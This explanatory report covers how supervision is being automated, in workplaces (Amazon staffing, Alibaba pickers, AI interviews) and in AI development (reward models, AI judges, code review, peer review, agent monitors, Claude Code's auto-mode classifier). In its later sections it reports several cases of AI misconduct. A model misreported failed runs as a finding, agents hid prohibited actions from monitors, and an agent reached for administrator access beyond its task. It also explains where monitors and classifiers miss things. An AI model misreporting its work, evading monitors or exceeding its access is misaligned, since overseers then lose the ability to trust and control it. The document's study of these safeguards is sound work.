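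Amazon concluded that the software could not deliver its benefits while managers ignored it. Its plans made "hard enforcement" a goal for 2026, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers keep overriding its automated staffing software* (2026). The internal documents projected savings of nearly 7 million labor hours and $193 million a year. Amazon disputes those figures as hypothetical, says the messages reflect the experience of a few managers, and maintains that managers stay in charge. If the enforcement goes ahead, the software will move from advising on station assignments toward making them alone, without having become any better at it. Nobody outside Amazon can tell whether the software or the managers are right about staffing, because overridden recommendations are never tested.

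Managers outside Amazon also override AI scheduling. *AI Powered Analytics*, from the scheduling vendor Indeavor, cites a study of 99 million shifts in which managers changed the AI-generated schedule for 84% of them, and credits the figure to a Harvard business write-up. Indeavor attributes the changes to bad data. Some changes may also be as small as a swapped name, so the figure doesn't show that most of the schedules were useless.

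The overrides may also improve the schedules. Kwon (2024), in *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores*, includes a chapter with Ananth Raman and Jorge Tamayo on how managers can raise a store's productivity by overriding an AI tool that forecasts demand and schedules staff. A store manager might know that two employees can't stand each other, or that a road closure will keep customers away on Thursday. The program has no access to this information unless someone enters it.

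Brookdale Senior Living, which runs over 650 care facilities in the United States, is a cautionary counterexample. *Lessons from an Amplified Mistake* recounts a Washington Post article about lawsuits and criticism over the company's scheduling algorithm, which critics blame for chronic understaffing that harmed residents. Scheduling one worker too few is more serious in a care home, where a resident may be left waiting for help to get to the toilet, than in a shop, where customers may have to queue.

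### Work handed out by a machine

*The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2022) tested how workers respond to software that assigns their tasks, not how well the software assigns them. For 15 days in a warehouse of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, half the pickers got their lists of items from a machine that supposedly ran an algorithm, and the other half got theirs from a human distributor. The experiment took place in 2019 with 50 workers, according to Olin Business School (2021).

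Warehouse workers rated algorithmic assignment as fairer by about one standard deviation, a large difference, and picked 15.56% to 17.86% more efficiently under it. The effect lasted beyond the first day, and a second experiment with other warehouse workers confirmed the main results. Americans in online experiments also thought algorithmic assignment was fairer.

Both groups' lists followed the same underlying rule, so the machine's assignments were no better than the person's, and the whole gain came from who appeared to be assigning. In Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms*, Bai attributes the gain to procedural justice, the sense that a process is fair whatever it produces. A picker who gets an awkward list from a colleague may suspect favoritism, which is harder to suspect of a machine. On this evidence, a firm could get the extra output by having a machine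 present assignments based on a rule that a manager wrote. The study therefore gives employers a reason to make supervision look automated, which is cheap, but provides very little evidence about whether software is good at supervising.

The Alibaba result may depend on what workers expect from human bosses. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) reviews conflicting earlier studies and notes that the studies that found productivity gains tend to involve workers who value impartiality, particularly where they expect a human manager to be biased. Its own experiment found that workers managed by AI tolerated lower pay without losing motivation.

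### Interviews by AI

The largest experiment is in hiring. In Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), a recruitment firm randomly assigned about 70,000 job applicants to be interviewed by a human recruiter, to be interviewed by an AI voice agent, or to choose between the two. The jobs were entry-level customer service posts in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). In all three groups, human recruiters evaluated the interview and a standardized test, then decided whom to hire.

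Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely, in relative terms, to get an offer than those interviewed by a person. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, reports 18% increases in job starts and in retention for at least a month. The people hired were no less productive. Professional recruiters whom Jabarian and Henkel asked beforehand had predicted otherwise.

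The likely mechanism is consistency. Recruiters each conduct the same interview a little differently, and a tired one may forget to ask about night shifts, so some of the difference between two applicants' interviews comes from the interviewers. In the transcripts, Jabarian and Henkel found that the AI's interviews were more structured and more alike while still responding to what each applicant said, and that this was associated with more information relevant to hiring. This advantage should matter most where many people repeat the same conversation thousands of times.

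About 7% of the AI interviews also had technical glitches, and applicants found the AI less natural, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. Recruiters took about twice as long to review the notes from AI interviews, which offset some of the time the firm saved on interviewing. Even so, nearly four in five applicants with a choice picked the AI, perhaps because they could book it at a convenient time.

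The interview was at level 3 on the scale of who decides, and people still made the hiring decision. The experiment is good evidence that, for one kind of job in one labor market, an AI can gather the information a supervisor needs to judge applicants, but it didn't test an AI that judges them itself.

A program can also be consistent without being fair, since it can apply an unfair rule the same way every time. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes Galdón-Clavell's audit of a semi-automated system that a public employment service used from 2017 to 2022. The overall results across about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings looked even, but they hid disparities by salary, age and between people who belonged to more than one group.

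### Work judged by a machine

In an experiment reported in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 people online to write captions for 20 photographs of daily life, such as a vendor squeezing oranges, and told them that captions should be interesting, effortful and accurate. Half learned that ChatGPT would grade their captions and half that a person would. Any caption that ranked in the top 30% for its picture earned an extra dollar, so both groups had the same reason to try.

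Those who expected ChatGPT wrote more in less time, averaging 251 characters in 85 seconds, against 229 characters in 94 seconds. But for a given length, their captions were worse by 12% to 21% of a standard deviation, whether doctoral students or an AI model graded them. They were also nearly twice as likely to use outside tools, which the experimenters inferred mainly from pasted text. Outside help doesn't explain the drop in quality, since captions written with it tended to be better.

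These effects are small, and workers had only a dollar a caption at stake, far less than in a career. Firms may accept the effects anyway because AI grading costs so much less. Three graduate students took an average of 54 hours each to grade everything, for $6,480 in total. The AI did it for $11.67, plus a day of one author's time to write and run the script. An employer could have AI grade every caption, check a sample by hand and still save nearly all the money. The harder problem is that workers who change what they produce to suit a cheap grader can make the grades less useful, and an employer couldn't detect this from the grades alone.

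*Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* describes a field experiment on AI that tracks employees' behavior, evaluates it and suggests improvements. The feedback raised productivity because the analysis was good, but telling employees that it came from AI lowered productivity because they thought less of it. A company might therefore get more out of its employees by not telling them. At Alibaba, by contrast, pickers worked faster when they believed an algorithm had assigned their lists. The difference may come from the supervisory task. Most people would rather have a machine divide up interchangeable lists, but being told how well one did is more personal. Two experiments in different firms can't settle this, but they suggest that workers' reactions to "AI management" depend on which supervisory task the AI performs.

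Workers can also push back. A study published in MIS Quarterly in January 2026 examined how Wikipedia's volunteer editors reacted to ClueBot, a program that removed vandalism from articles without asking anyone, during weeks of public debate in 2010 over whether to approve it. University of Colorado Boulder's *The rise of the bot boss* (2026) explains that ClueBot caught about 70% of the edits that people identified as vandalism, but could also overrule an honest contributor. Contributors couldn't change the bot, so they went to the committee that decided what bots could do, and the committee went back to the developers. The developers refined the bot's rules and limited its authority, contributors got a formal way to challenge its decisions, and its error rate fell over time.

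This case study covers one old bot and has no comparison group. Wikipedia is also an unusually good place to complain, because editors argue in public and, as volunteers, can leave without losing a paycheck, while a picker with a score of 86% has neither advantage.

### What workers lose

*From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) studies ordinary workplaces, where workers have fewer places to take a complaint. It draws on interviews with 16 American workers about the AI or automated systems they used. In five cases, the system acted as a kind of manager by scheduling people, allocating resources or recommending a decision that everyone then treated as the starting point. Two of these five workers were crew members at chains, and the others were a recruiting director, a marketing manager and a supply chain analyst.

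In all five cases, people had to explain departing from the software's recommendation but not following it. The recruiting director could in theory choose any candidate, but said that once the recommendation was on the screen, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." Such a system is formally at level 1, but if hardly anyone bothers to defend a different choice, it works more like level 2, with people signing off on what the program proposes, even though overriding it is allowed. This doesn't happen everywhere. Amazon's managers constantly overrode their software, and a manager with targets to meet has more reason to disagree with the software than someone who only has to explain their choice in a meeting.

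One crew member described three people who start at 4:30 and finish at noon, with the same one always working at the bar. The crew member guessed that the software rewarded speed but couldn't find out. The pattern over weeks bothered the crew more than any single assignment would have, and the system gave them no way to inspect it. Workers may lose the goodwill seen in the Alibaba warehouse after months of watching a colleague get the better station, which gives them far more reason for suspicion than fifteen days of similar pick lists.

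The crew also lost someone they could ask for schedule changes. Before the software, a worker who needed Thursday off could go to the manager, offer to close on Saturday, and learn how such favors worked. The same crew member told Lee and colleagues, "I miss the connections I had with managers". At the other crew member's workplace, a person now came in once a week to check that the staff were following the system. The supply chain analyst complained instead that colleagues who ignored the system disrupted everyone else's plans. Both complaints may be valid, because a rota that depends on everyone's compliance leaves less room for favors than one that a manager adjusts during the week.

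Sixteen interviews can show that these losses happen and how, but not how common they are. Larger surveys have found similar effects. In a survey of Norwegian workers published by FEPS, a European think tank, algorithmic management was associated with less autonomy, a heavier workload, lower trust and more stress, though workplace conditions made a considerable difference. Such a survey can't separate the effect of the software from that of working for the kind of employer that buys it.

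Platform workers, such as delivery riders who get their jobs through an app, have the fewest human managers to appeal to. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), on gig work in India, reports complaints that newly recruited workers get more orders and better pay than experienced ones. The platform may have a commercial reason, such as keeping recruits from quitting in their first week, but the workers can only guess. The study also credits algorithmic management with opening up access to work, which matters to people a human dispatcher might have turned away.

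Clarity seems to matter more than how much the software controls. *When Algorithms Manage Humans* (2025) examined how well the benefits of good personnel practices carried through to gig workers' performance. The link was strong where software controlled little, and also where it controlled a lot under clear, correctable rules. It was weakest in between, where workers found the control hard to interpret. The study wasn't an experiment, so the pattern could have other causes, but it fits both the Wikipedia editors, who got a way to correct the bot, and the crew at the bar, who didn't.

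Scheduling software that treats everyone alike won't give the good shifts to the manager's friends, but it also won't make an exception for a worker with a sick child unless someone has built one in. A firm can still prevent much of the favoritism if software drafts the schedule and a person considers requests for exceptions, though this lets some favoritism back in.

### How far the work itself is automated

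As of late 2026, the paired test mostly contradicts the bottom-up assumption that work is automated before its supervision, at least for picking, driving, cooking and caring. The ratings below are rough and describe workplaces that already rely heavily on software to schedule, monitor and judge workers, which many workplaces don't.

| | The work itself | Assigning it | Monitoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
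| Warehouse picking | 0 for finding and handling the item | 2 to 3 | 3 |
| Delivery driving | 0 for handling the vehicle | 3 on platforms, 1 to 2 elsewhere | 3 |
| Restaurant work | 0, with single steps at 3 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Care work | 0 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 |

Automation of the work may catch up with automation of its supervision soonest in warehouse picking. Robots already move the shelves in Amazon's warehouses, and Fortune (2025) reports that internal memos suggested robots might spare the company some 600,000 future hires. Amazon said the memos reflected one team's view. The figure also counts avoided hires rather than dismissals.

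Delivery work is divided in much the same way as picking. Desmarais describes a European Commission and International Labour Organization report that found French logistics firms using AI to plan routes and send drivers real-time traffic and delivery information, which can also turn into extensive surveillance of the drivers. People still do the driving, except in the driverless taxis operating in several American cities. There the order is reversed, with the car driving itself and people helping it remotely when it gets stuck.

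The physical work in restaurants and care homes has hardly been automated, for the reasons Simon gave about hands and varied surroundings. Supervision is not necessarily automated much further, as care homes show. Software can count the aides on a floor, but scanners don't record whether an aide was patient with a frightened resident, so people still do most of the monitoring, even where a program writes the rota.

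In Alibaba's customer service, by contrast, AI took over some of the work being supervised, because that work is typing. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes an experiment in August 2024 with 647 service workers and 680,676 online chats. The 302 workers in the treatment group supervised an AI agent in the chats it was eligible to handle and answered the remaining chats themselves, while the other workers handled every chat themselves. Alibaba paid by volume for the eligible chats, whether the AI or the worker had dealt with the customer. For part of each day, workers whom software had been counting and scoring now supervised a machine doing work they used to do. The day after the experiment ended, Alibaba began giving the system to all of its service workers.

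## Grading and reviewing what AI systems produce

Alibaba's service workers could supervise an AI agent's chats themselves, but companies that train AI models have far more output to check than any staff could read. Developers faced this problem before useful chatbots existed and dealt with it by automating the grading.

### Reward models

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a score called a reward, and adjusts itself to increase that score. A video game already has a score, but Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) explain in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that it is unclear how to write a formula for how well a robot has scrambled an egg. A person could watch the robot and score it, but training can take thousands of hours.

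Their solution was to have people judge a small sample of the practice and to train a second program to predict those judgments. Contractors watched two clips of a simulated robot or a video game, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. An average comparison took them three to five seconds. From these choices a neural network, the reward model, learned to give any clip a score, r. For two pieces of work a and b, the reward model predicts that a person will prefer a with probability

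P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two clips' scores. If both clips score 1, the predicted chance that the person prefers a is 50%. If a scores 2 and b scores 1, it is 73%. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the person's actual choice, so in the second case it is 0.31 if the person picked a and 1.31 if the person picked b. Training adjusts the network's scores to reduce these penalties. Chess ratings work similarly, with a gap in points between two players corresponding to one player's chance of winning. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which caps any prediction at 95%, however far apart the scores are.

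The programs practiced their tasks while people compared samples of their behavior and the reward model learned from those comparisons. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the programs did. In one set of robot tasks, each task used 700 comparisons, which is 35 minutes to an hour of work at three to five seconds per comparison. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback.

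The contractors had to keep making comparisons during training, because a program that practices for long enough may find behavior that the reward model scores highly but a person would reject. The new comparisons kept this from happening. People also still described each task in a sentence or two and judged whether the finished behavior was what they had wanted.

### AI feedback in place of human choices

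Developers later applied the method to chatbots by having people compare two answers instead of two clips, which typically took tens of thousands of human choices. Anthropic tested how many of these choices it could do without by having an AI model make every choice about which answer was less harmful (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022, *Constitutional AI*). People supplied a few worked examples and a list of roughly ten principles, called the "constitution".

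The training has two stages. In the first, a model trained only to be helpful answers prompts that crowdworkers wrote to provoke harmful replies. For instance, it recommends an app when asked for help getting into a neighbor's wifi. Automatic instructions then tell the model to identify what is harmful in its answer, and then to rewrite it accordingly. These steps can repeat several times with different principles, and the developers then train the model on the final versions.

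In the second stage, the model writes two answers to each prompt, and an AI model picks the one that better fits a principle, as if answering a multiple-choice question. Those picks, mixed with human choices about which answers are more *helpful*, train a reward model. The remaining steps are the same as in the 2017 method.

Bai and colleagues tested the idea on 438 pairs of answers that researchers had already ranked. Large models that reasoned step by step before choosing were nearly as accurate as reward models trained on several hundred thousand human choices. Crowdworkers also preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones trained on human judgments of harm. The second result matters more because the crowdworkers had not supplied the training choices.

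The human part of the job had become smaller and more like management. People wrote the principles, in what the paper calls "a fairly ad hoc and iterative way", and they still judged helpfulness and tested the finished assistant. A person can read ten principles in a minute but can't read tens of thousands of labels that quickly, and developers no longer have to hire people to relabel everything when they change the policy. But nobody reads most of the AI's individual choices, so if it applies a principle oddly, the developers may find out only when the finished assistant does something strange.

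### Judges with written scoring rules

An AI judge is a general-purpose model that scores or compares pieces of work by following written instructions. Unlike a reward model, it does not have to be trained for the job, so anyone who can write the instructions can use one. The instructions often include a rubric, a list of what good work must contain. The person's job shifts from grading to writing the rubric and, in careful organizations, grading a sample by hand to check whether the judge's grades match.

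In the simplest arrangement, the judge gives a score from one to five. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, which reports early experiments on AI-written summaries, describes a way to get a finer score. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so the experimenters averaged the five scores, weighted by their probabilities. If the judge assigns a 60% probability to four and 40% to five, the summary scores 4.4.

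AI judges are cheap, as the caption-grading experiment showed, but they are least useful where good work is hard to describe. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on its own staff's tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by hand. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65% of the rubric items, but that all of their work would have been rejected or sent back if a human employee had submitted it. A person still had to find and fix the mistakes in each piece.

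One of those mistakes would have been difficult for an automatic grader to notice. In a pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' responses too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The report would satisfy a rubric that asked for a clearly stated finding backed by data, so someone had to ask whether the data meant anything.

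Epoch also dropped the task of making basic charts because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 now usually does it acceptably on the first try. Epoch has partly automated this task in its daily work.

### Favoring their own work

Hong's follow-up in November 2026, titled *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested newer models, and none of the six met the standard for employees. The models also preferred their own output to better human work. This is a serious fault in a supervisor, because a company that asked an AI judge whether an AI was ready to take over someone's job could be told yes while the person was still doing the job better.

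A model's tendency to favor its own work when grading, which researchers call self-preference, is hard to measure because the model's own work is sometimes better. The early summary experiments compared the score a judge gave another model's summary with the score it gave its own summary of the same article. If GPT-4 gave Claude 2's summary a 2 and its own a 3, Claude's normalized score was 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.4, where 0.5 would mean no preference. That score might reflect bias, or GPT-4 might have written the better summary.

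*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reviews competing explanations for why models favor their own output. Quality accounts for part of the preference, but some bias remains after researchers adjust for it, and this bias extends to other models in the same family. Models may favor text that is familiar to them. They may also recognize their own writing, although the evidence for this is only correlational. Or a model may treat a certain style as good, and so both write in it and reward it.

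The remedy depends on the explanation. If AI judges are influenced by being told who wrote something, removing the name should help. If they are influenced by style, removing the name won't help, and the organization needs a different AI judge or a human reviewer.

An experiment in *The Quiet Bundling* suggests that names aren't the main problem, at least for code. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex each graded 25 Python snippets randomly labeled as the work of Claude, Codex, a human programmer or no particular author. Neither agent gave meaningfully higher grades to code with its own company's label, and both graded code somewhat higher when the label credited a human. The sample was small, and because the experiment varied only the label, it could have missed a bias toward a familiar style.

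Using more capable models as graders may not reduce their bias toward their own work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more capable models were no less biased and were sometimes more so. That fits the early summary experiments, where GPT-4 was much better than two weaker models at recognizing its own writing.

### Reviewing code

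An AI code reviewer reads a proposed change alongside the existing code and comments on anything that looks wrong. The author, which may be another AI agent, answers the comments or fixes the faults, and automated tests run. A person or a preset rule then determines whether the change is merged. Where the need for human approval depends on risk, as at Anthropic, some low-risk changes can be merged with little or no human review.

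Companies that sell AI reviewers can easily count the faults their products find, but the count is a poor guide to quality. A better measure is the catch rate, the share of real errors that a reviewer finds. Suppose an AI reviewer finds 90 genuine faults in a month. Its catch rate is 90% if that month's code contained 100 faults, but only 30% if it contained 300. The developers see the same 90 comments in both cases, and in the second they learn about the other 210 faults later, from users. A firm can estimate the catch rate sooner by planting known errors in some code changes and counting how many the reviewer reports.

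A newer purpose of review is to guard against the agent itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists reviews of proposed code changes among the measures that can block its models from causing harm inside the company. A reviewer that is good at finding mistakes may be worse at catching sabotage, because mistakes often look wrong, while an agent would try to disguise sabotage.

### Reviewing scientific papers

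Researchers have tested AI reviewers more thoroughly in science, where journals and conferences ask experts to criticize a paper before accepting it. The AI conference AAAI received more than 30,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before, and recruited over 28,000 people to handle them. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the conference's trial of an AI reviewer. All 22,977 papers that reached full review got one review labeled as AI-generated and at least two human ones. The AI gave no scores or recommendations and did not replace any people. Generating the reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar a paper, which OpenAI paid.

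The system made five passes over each paper, looking for errors in its story (roughly, how it sets up the problem), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. During some passes the model could run code to test the paper's mathematics or search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, criticized the draft and revised it. Another automated check flagged possible problems, such as a revealed author's name, and a person inspected them.

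To measure how often AI review catches errors, Biswas and colleagues took papers from the previous year's conference and had an AI model insert 783 errors, each in a separate copy of a paper. They compared the full system with a model given a single instruction to review the paper.

| Type of planted error | Caught with one instruction | Caught by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% |
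| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All errors | 43% | 64% |

The improvement is large, but the full system still missed more than a third of the errors. It did worst on errors about significance. The separate pass for significance caught 53% of them, more than the finished review did, so the AI found some problems and then left them out of the review. The test has no score for human reviewers to compare with. An AI model also wrote the errors, and an AI judge decided whether each review had caught them, so the test may leave out kinds of error that AI models rarely produce or notice.

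Biswas and colleagues also surveyed authors and committee members and received 5,834 responses. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones for identifying technical errors and 0.61 higher for raising points they hadn't considered. They also thought the AI reviews focused more on minor issues and were somewhat more likely to contain technical errors. In written comments, the most common complaint was that the AI judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly, which matches the low catch rate for significance. Respondents were volunteers and knew which reviews came from the AI, so enthusiasts and opponents may both be overrepresented.

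People made all the decisions, and the AI reviews seem to have influenced them only a little. Among committee members who answered, 13.8% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

ICLR, another large AI conference, had kept AI further from the decision in 2025. In a randomized trial, an AI gave feedback to human reviewers but wrote no official reviews. Biswas and colleagues cite a report in the journal *Nature* that more than half of researchers now use AI for peer review, often against guidance. They also cite *The AI Review Lottery* (2024), a study of ICLR reviews, which found that AI-assisted reviews boosted papers' scores and acceptance rates.

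By late 2026 the AI reviews were better. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI reviews with 134 human reviews of 124 draft papers, taken from a Harvard service that pays experts well to comment on colleagues' work. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% had rated their human review's quality as high or very high. King directs the institute that developed the service, so he had little obvious reason to understate the quality of its reviews.

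Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same drafts twice, once with the human reviewers' instructions and no tools, and once with instructions written for an AI and web access. The judge was GPT-5.5, a model from a different company. It first selected the topics a review should cover from each paper alone, so that a review wouldn't lose marks for not discussing figures if the paper had none. It then compared the human and AI reviews on those topics.

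In *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, Dolan (2026) reports that the AI reviews scored higher than the human reviews on every criterion, though King and Worthington had expected a mixed result. The AI reviews contained no invented sources and had about a third of the human reviews' rate of incorrect claims. Because an AI judge may favor AI writing, King and Worthington also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style and asked former editors of major journals to compare a sample without knowing which reviews were which. The editors preferred the AI reviews in a large majority of cases.

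The AAAI respondents had thought AI reviews were more prone to technical errors than human ones. King and Worthington probably found otherwise because they tested a better model, as the AAAI reviews date from 2025. But they also checked claims against the manuscripts, while the survey recorded impressions. They cite two other recent comparisons, which disagree with each other. In one, on 119 articles, human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In the other, on 40 cardiology manuscripts, two editors rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

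The Harvard experiment is good evidence that AI can write more useful comments on a draft than a well-paid expert. But its human reviewers were not choosing what to publish, and King and Worthington did not measure whether authors improved their papers by following the advice, or what would happen if every journal switched to AI review. Some AAAI respondents worried that authors would start tailoring their papers to AI reviewers, and a paper that exploited a weakness in one popular model could then get past many journals at once.

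### Monitoring agents

An AI agent can run commands or send email for hours before it has a finished product to review. Developers therefore also use AI monitors, which go through what agents have done and flag anything suspicious. Anthropic's *Risk Report* distinguishes this monitoring, which happens after the agent acts, from measures that block an action before it takes effect.

Most monitoring relies on what an agent writes, including its reasoning as it works. This is becoming less dependable because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's.

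Lindsey's team, which studies what happens inside Anthropic's models, has responded by working on monitors that examine a model's internal activity directly. Some of its tools translate that activity into text, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on them in production. As of December 2026, the team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

Agents have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide prohibited actions, and monitors have missed some misconduct. When something goes wrong, people still have to work out why the agent did it and explain the incident to the public. Lindsey describes this as a growing part of the team's work, so automating monitoring has created some new supervisory work.

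### When two checks miss the same errors

If no single check is reliable enough, the obvious response is to add another. How much this helps depends on whether the checks fail on the same cases. Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, the second reviewer also misses 10% of what got past the first, and 1% of faults survive both. If they fail on exactly the same cases, the second reviewer catches nothing new and 10% survive. In general,

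share that both miss = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses.

If two reviewers each catch 90% of 1,000 faulty changes, 10 get past both when their misses are independent, 50 when the second reviewer misses half of what the first missed, and 100 when they miss the same ones. Testing the reviewers separately won't reveal the difference, because each catches 90% in all three cases. A firm has to give both reviewers the same planted errors and count how many neither reports.

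Two copies of one model have the same training and probably many of the same blind spots. If GPT-6 Astra overlooked its own response limit when it wrote up the 22% of failed runs, a second copy reviewing the write-up might well overlook it too. Using models from different companies, as King and Worthington did, should help, but those models may have been trained on much of the same public text and can still share mistakes.

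Asking a different question can also make a check more independent. AAAI's five passes caught far more errors than one general instruction, though they used more computing. Running a program is a different kind of check from reading it, and can expose a fault that every reader missed.

Adding a human reviewer to an AI reviewer can catch more faults than adding a second AI, even if the human misses more faults when working alone. Suppose the first AI misses 10% of faults and a human misses 40%, independently of the AI. Together they miss 4%. If a second AI also misses 10% overall, but misses half of the faults the first one missed, the two AIs together miss 5%.

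The AAAI survey gives some reason to think that people and AI miss different things. Among committee members who answered, 47% agreed that the AI review had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. These are opinions, and nobody counted how much the human and AI reviews overlapped. Using both also loses its advantage if the person reads the AI's verdict first and goes along with it.

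### Which was automated first

Under the bottom-up assumption, AI takes over the work well before the checking. In the cases here, the gap was often short, and in one case AI may be further along in checking the work than in doing it. The ratings below are rough and use the same scale for who decides.

| | The work | Evaluating it | Which led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training chatbots | 3: a model writes the answers | 3: a reward model or AI judge scores most of them by standards people set | The work, briefly |
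| Writing code with agents | 3: an agent writes the change | 2: AI reviewers list faults and a person can overrule them | The work |
| Scientific papers | 0 to 1: people write most papers, some with AI help | 1: an AI comments and people decide | Close to even |
| Agents acting on their own | 3: the agent chooses its steps | 1 to 3: monitors flag conduct and people investigate | The work |

Whether AI automates the review of scientific papers before the research itself depends on whether we compare tasks or authority. AI seems to be further along with reviewing tasks, since its reviews beat those of paid experts while the models Epoch tested fell short on research tasks. The comparison is loose, because Epoch asked whether work was good enough to use and King and Worthington asked only which of two reviews was better. AI has taken over very little authority in either reviewing or research,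 because people still choose which papers to accept.

The order of automation is hardest to establish in training. The simulated robot in 2017 learned its backflip by earning points from the reward model, which learned from clips of the robot's attempts, so neither could have been automated first.

An AI grader differs from the software that supervises people in a warehouse. Timing a picker doesn't teach a robot to find the right box, but developers can use the grader's scores as the reward for training the next model, so better grading speeds up the automation of the work itself. If the grader overrates long answers or answers in its own style, the next model will learn to produce more of them.

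## Approving what AI agents do

A grader can reject a bad report after an AI has written it, but reviewing an agent's work afterward is too late if the agent has already deleted the wrong files. Coding agents therefore ask for approval before they take actions that could do harm. At first, the user had to answer every request. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both let users have a second AI answer instead.

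### One command, two kinds of approval

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a project's code, and it can sit on the developer's computer or on a server shared with colleagues. The agent lists the branches on the shared server, picks those whose names match a pattern and writes a command to delete them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adapts this case from the company's log of incidents. The request is vague, the deletion is hard to undo, and the developer may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

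Under manual approval, Claude Code asks the developer before taking most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes* documentation. A developer may therefore answer dozens of prompts in an afternoon. If a command deletes branches, the prompt shows the code, and the developer has to work out which branches it would delete and who else uses them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 user reports, concludes that too many prompts with too little information drive users to allow everything.

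Anthropic calls its automated approval "auto mode". With a few exceptions, an action goes through three steps:

1. Claude Code applies any rules that the user or employer has set, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt.
2. It lets through actions that only read, such as listing the branches, and most edits to files in the project folder.
3. It sends the rest, including the deletion, to a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks each action.

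The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's actions and the project's standing instructions. Claude Code removes the agent's own explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward a bad decision. It also removes the results of earlier actions, because a file or web page might contain hostile text. As a result, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't check whether the agent looked the name up or made it up.

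The classifier's fast first stage answers yes or no and leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons through the same information before deciding. In Anthropic's March 2026 test on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, the first stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5%, and both stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, adding the second stage raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

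The classifier should block the deletion of the shared branches, because "clean up old branches" doesn't clearly authorize it. The agent receives the reason and can either look for a safer way to continue, perhaps by deleting only the local branches, or ask the developer. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the prompted action.

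A single block doesn't bring the person back because too many blocks would be false alarms. Suppose 100 of 100,000 actions are dangerous and the classifier performs as it did in March. It would block 83 dangerous actions and about 400 harmless ones. If every block interrupted somebody, about five in six interruptions would be unnecessary.

The default rules block actions such as irreversibly destroying data, sending private data outside the organization, weakening security and interfering with other people's work. Some of them protect other human checkpoints. For example, the classifier is supposed to stop an agent from approving its own code change or merging one that no person has approved. Inside Anthropic, an agent that was supposed to set up read-only access to billing tried to use a role with full administrative control, and the classifier stopped it.

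### From preview to default

Anthropic announced a preview of auto mode on March 24, 2026, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), a post on the software developer Simon Willison's blog. Team plan customers got the preview first, and Anthropic's own *Auto mode for Claude Code* advised them to use it in isolated environments. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14, according to its announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An October update to that announcement extended the default to most Claude apps on those plans from the end of that month. In current versions of Claude Code, interactive sessions start in auto mode on every plan unless a setting specifies another mode.

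This moves approval from level 2 on the scale of who decides, where a person signs off, to level 3, where software decides alone. The agent was already choosing its own commands at level 3, so in this case the work was automated before its supervision, as the bottom-up assumption predicts.

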